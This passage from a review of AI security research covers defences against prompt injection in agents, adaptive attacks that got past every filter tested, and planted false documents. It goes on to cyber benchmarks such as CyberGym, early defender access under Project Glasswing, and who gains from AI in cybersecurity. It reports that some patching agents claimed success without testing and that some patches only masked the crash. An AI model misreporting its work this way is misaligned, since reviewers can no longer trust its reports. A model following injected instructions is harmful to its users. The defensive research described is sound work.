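Shi has worked on both kinds of defence, and the papers present them as compatible. The PromptArmor paper suggests combining PromptArmor with system-level defences, including Progent and CaMeL. Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on agents whose models already resisted injections well.

| Agent model | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|
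| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Meta-SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model that researchers trained to resist prompt injections. The training method, SecAlign, pairs each input that contains an injection with two answers, one that follows the user and one that follows the attacker, and trains the model to prefer the first.

Progent stopped more than 90% of the attacks that got past each model. The remaining success rates represent only a few test cases, and the attacks tested were not adaptive. Under the adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues, success against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo rose from 2% to 96%. Against such an attack, Progent combined with Meta-SecAlign would be about as secure as Progent with an ordinary model.

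Layered defences help most when they fail for different reasons. Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tested, even when they combined several, but still considered filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. A filter and a tool-call policy have less in common than two filters do. PromptArmor could even help Progent by cleaning tool results before the model that updates the policy reads them. However, these tests paired Progent with resistant models, not with PromptArmor. Each defence alone made agents nearly useless on AgentDyn, so combining them might make agents even less useful there.

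### Where developers stand in 2026

Developers now use several layers of defense. Christodorescu and colleagues, who include researchers at Google and Meta, report that companies commonly add approval for sensitive actions, limited permissions and monitoring to whatever resistance the model itself has to attacks. Google also offers Model Armor, one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated.

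Training has made some commercial models more resistant, but unevenly. When Geng and colleagues planted simple instructions in question-answering tasks, the attacks succeeded 31% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70% against GPT-5 and 83% against Gemini 3 Pro. Standard attacks on AgentDojo almost never worked against GPT-5-nano, but the strongest version of Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded against it on 52% of single attempts.

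Geng and colleagues also cite a 2026 statement by OpenAI that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible lies. A lie may contain no instruction for a filter to find. When Geng and colleagues planted false information in documents that a model used to answer questions, the attack succeeded in 81% of cases without a defence and 82% with PromptArmor. Progent would not help either, because it checks only tool calls.

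## CyberGym and the argument over whether AI helps attackers or defenders

Progent and PromptArmor protect agents from attackers. Agents can also search software for vulnerabilities, which helps maintainers fix them and criminals exploit them. CyberGym measures part of this ability. In their 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues ask whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

### How CyberGym tests an agent

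Wang and colleagues built CyberGym from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the video software FFmpeg. The vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds random inputs to open-source programs and records which inputs crash them.

In the main task, the agent gets the code from before the patch, a working copy of the program and a description of the flaw. The median description has 24 words, while the median project has 387,491 lines of code. The agent has to produce a proof of concept, such as a malformed image file that crashes the program. It can submit an attempt, see what happened and try again.

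Automatic checks called sanitizers stop the program with an error report when it misuses memory, for instance by reading past the end of a stored image. The agent succeeds only if its input triggers such a crash in the unpatched version but not in the patched one. Without the second condition, a crash from an unrelated flaw would also count.

CyberGym has four difficulty levels, which differ in what the agent gets:

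- Level 0 provides only the unpatched code, so the agent has to find a flaw by itself.
- Level 1, the main task, adds the description.
- Level 2 adds a crash report showing where in the code the failure occurs.
- Level 3 adds the patch and the patched code, which an attacker would also have once the maintainers publish a fix.

CyberGym relies on sanitizers, so it covers only memory-safety flaws, mostly in programs written in C and C++. Such flaws make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. It therefore misses serious flaws that don't cause a crash, such as one that shows a web shop's customers each other's invoices.

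### From 22% to near the ceiling

In the 2025 experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 17.9% of the full set of tasks. On a random subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on 22.0% with extended reasoning and 7.7% with minimal reasoning. Agents did best when a very short input could trigger the flaw. They succeeded only around 10% of the time when the original proof of concept was longer than 100 bytes, as it was in about two-thirds of the tasks.

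In 759 failed attempts, the agent's input crashed the patched version too, and 35 of these inputs still crashed the latest version. Wang and colleagues traced the 35 inputs to 9 zero-days, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. They also found 18 incomplete patches, which had left part of the original flaw in place. They then ran agents on 431 projects without describing any flaw to them, and the agents found another 25 zero-days, for a total of 34.

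Scores rose quickly in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which cites the system card Anthropic published with the model in April. That score covers all 1,507 tasks with one attempt each, so it is not directly comparable with GPT-5's result on the subset. By August, a scoreboard from the security company TrendAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. TrendAI put its own system more than 12 points ahead of both. It reported that 30% of the system's proofs of concept used no language model, so the highest scores partly measure the software around the model.

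The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that the main task no longer separates the best systems from one another. Several companies claim scores above 90%, and some of the remaining failures come from flaws in the test, such as a description that doesn't match the patch. The difference between 90% and 95% may therefore reflect tuning to the benchmark more than skill.

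Memorisation is another possible problem. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in how four 2025 models performed on flaws disclosed before and after their training cutoffs. However, the newest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025, so researchers cannot repeat this check on models trained on later data, which could have seen every task.

A near-perfect score on CyberGym shows that an agent can usually reproduce a known memory flaw from a description and the source code. This ability can help maintainers confirm bug reports, and it can help attackers target people who have not installed a patch. But the agent may be unable to find an unknown flaw, or to turn a crash into control of a computer. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites results from ExploitGym, a benchmark of that last step by several of Shi's co-authors. Mythos Preview produced working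 exploits for 157 of the benchmark's 898 vulnerabilities, or about 17%.

### From discovery to patch

The Frontier AI Cybersecurity Observatory, a public tracking project, includes CyberGym, ExploitGym, and CyberGym-E2E, the follow-up to CyberGym that also tests discovery and patching, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026).

In the full task, the agent gets the code and the tools to build it, but no description. Shi and colleagues count a run as a success if the agent's input crashes the program, its patch stops that crash, and the project's own tests still pass. In an easier, patch-only task, the agent starts with a proof of concept and a crash report. Each run had a 90-minute limit and, except in the last row below, a $10 limit.

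| Model | Tasks | Patch only | Full task | Full task, original flaw fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 615 | 82.3% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 920 | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 920 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 920 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 920 | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The agents were much better at fixing a flaw they had been shown than at finding one. Opus 4.6 did far better without the cost limit. The last column is lower because agents often found and fixed a different flaw from the one the task was based on. Shi and colleagues also count this as a success.

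A patch can pass these checks and still be flawed. A small fraction of the patches only added a condition at the point of the crash and left the underlying defect in place. Some agents also claimed success without testing their patch. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend that people review agents' patches before using them.

Newer models also do well on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a different test of finding and patching flaws. GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0% on it in early November.

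### Why AI may favour attackers at first

Guo and colleagues assessed AI by its marginal risk, meaning the threats it creates or worsens beyond what attackers could already do. They divided attacks on computer systems into seven steps, from gathering information to the final damage, and defence into five. For each step, they rated the evidence of AI use on a four-point scale, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale real-world use.

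In 2025 they found that most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research, while AI-driven scams were already widespread. In one scam in Hong Kong, criminals used a deepfake of a chief financial officer on a video call to steal $25 million. Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite a 260% rise in voice phishing from 2022 to 2023, but that figure does not show how much of the rise was due to AI.

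They predict that attackers will gain more in the short term, starting from the fact that defensive tools can also be used to attack. Criminals can find flaws with the same tools that maintainers use, and a model that writes good patches can also write malware. Since the tools help both sides, the prediction depends on differences in how attackers and defenders can use them.

One difference is that mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker needs only one success and can usually retry after a failure, while a defender has to stop every attack. A false alarm may shut down a service that people need, and a faulty automatic patch can break the program, so people have to check the patch first.

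Even a good patch protects only those who install it. Organisations first have to test it and resolve conflicts with other software, and some old systems never get it. Guo and colleagues cite an average delay of 471 days for hospitals. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published patch to learn what it fixes, a situation that CyberGym's Level 3 imitates.

Attackers also care more about scale, and defenders about reliability. Someone attacking a million devices can profit even if the AI fails on most of them. A hospital needs its systems to work every day, and its staff may not trust a detector that flags a program without an explanation.

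The last premise is that AI makes attacks cheaper. If an attack has a 1% chance of success and each attempt costs $1,000, it is profitable only when the target is worth more than $100,000. At $10 an attempt, that threshold falls to $1,000, so many more people and small businesses become worth attacking. They are also the least able to pay for better protection. In the tests behind Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, a successful attack by an agent typically cost a few dollars and took minutes, though a real criminal would have other costs, such as avoiding arrest.

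More speculatively, Guo and colleagues argue that attackers and defenders may find different flaws in the same program because AI output is partly random. Defenders would then patch flaws that attackers were not using. The evidence from the Berkeley benchmarks is mixed. Only about a third of GPT-5.4's successes in CyberGym-E2E fixed the original flaw, which suggests that separate searches often find different flaws. But in the open-ended search, GPT-5 found 4 of the 7 zero-days that GPT-4.1 found.

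The paper's assessment of patching is out of date. In 2025 Guo and colleagues saw little real-world use of AI to write patches, but agents in CyberGym-E2E fixed more than 80% of flaws when they had a crash report. This only partly weakens the argument about slow patching, because users still have to install the fixes.

### Why defenders may gain later

In the long term, Guo and colleagues expect the advantage to move gradually towards defenders. Attackers can't use flaws that defenders have already fixed, so new flaws should become harder and more expensive to find, provided defenders remove flaws faster than programmers add them. AI could help with this by reducing the expert work needed to prove mathematically that a program has certain security properties. Few programs have such proofs now because they take so much work. Large organisations also have more computing power and expertise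 than most attackers, and stronger law enforcement could mean more serious consequences for attackers who fail.

Their recommendations aim to speed up this change:

- Researchers should build benchmarks for each step of an attack, keep them up to date and track real attacks.
- Defenders should combine AI with existing program-analysis tools, which can check an AI-written patch, and use AI to translate old C code into safer languages such as Rust.
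- Developers of agents should build in limits such as permission controls on tools, which Progent provides.
- AI companies should test models more thoroughly before release, disclose more about them and give defenders access before attackers.
- The public needs better education about AI-enabled scams.

### What happened when defenders got a model first

Project Glasswing put the early-access recommendation into practice. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and itself, for defensive work. IBM joined in May. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not take part, because Anthropic's terms bar them from all its models.

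Mosk used this exclusion to estimate the effect of access. The main analysis compares the 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026, using the model

log(1 + Nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β(Gᵢ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ.

Here Nᵢₜ is the number of vulnerabilities in firm i's products that became public in month t, αᵢ represents lasting differences between firms, δₜ represents changes that affect all firms in a given month, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation. Gᵢ × Postₜ equals 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has access and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much more the number of disclosures grew at firms with access than at firms without it.

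The estimate of β was 0.784, which means disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms (e^0.784 ≈ 2.2), or about 36 more per firm each month. Adding nine Russian firms to the comparison made almost no difference. Disclosures of vulnerabilities with a high potential impact rose about two and a half times, so the increase was not limited to minor ones.

The firms with access were not a random sample and are much larger than most of the Chinese firms, which also work under different rules, including a duty to report flaws to a government ministry within two days. Mosk found no sign that these rules changed around the launch. The Chinese firms could use domestic AI models, so the study measures the advantage of Mythos Preview over weaker AI rather than over no AI at all.

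The size of the effect also depends on the comparison group. Relative to 26 large firms outside China, disclosures rose by only about 40%, and the statistical evidence was weaker. That comparison stops in May 2026, before other firms may have gained access, so it covers at most two months of Glasswing. Because the effect grew over time, this short period may explain part of the difference.

More disclosures could also have helped attackers by showing them where to look. Mosk checked this using public catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. After the launch, this share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, because the Glasswing firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was exploiting. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change noticeably relative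 to the large non-Chinese firms. The data rule out a doubling of that number but not a moderate rise or fall.

These results support giving defenders early access, but they do not refute the prediction by Guo and colleagues. That prediction is about AI that both sides can use, while Glasswing gave defenders a model that attackers lacked.

The study's evidence on slow patching is also mixed. Glasswing firms were as quick as before to fix the flaws that one outside programme reported to them. But Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most still undisclosed, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Firms may therefore be finding flaws faster than they can fix them. The study does not show when users installed the fixes.

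There is less evidence on how attackers use AI. Shi and colleagues state that attackers already use agents in real attacks, citing a 2025 report by Anthropic. The catalogues in Mosk's study record that someone exploited a flaw, but not whether they used AI. There is clearer evidence that models can carry out long attacks in tests. Mosk cites an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, with nobody defending the network.

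### How long a head start lasts

Early access helps defenders only until attackers get a comparable model. Attackers could, for example, use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of models released four and five months earlier. In its 2025 tests the gap was six to ten months. AISI does not treat the gap as a forecast, and a restricted model such as Mythos Preview may keep its lead for longer.

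A five-month head start is useful to a company finding and fixing its own flaws. But it is far shorter than the 471 days hospitals take on average to install a fix, so many users would still be running old versions when attackers caught up. Those attackers could then use the patches made during the head start to find the flaws in the old versions.

The head start also favored some countries. Mosk compares Anthropic's restriction to an export control set by a private company, because it let a mostly American group of firms find and remove flaws more easily than comparable Chinese and Russian firms could. Some of the benefit reached other non-Chinese firms. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese firms.

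The gap between countries may not last either. On ExploitBench, another test of writing exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. But on the Vals AI test in November, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored within three points of GPT-6 Sol.
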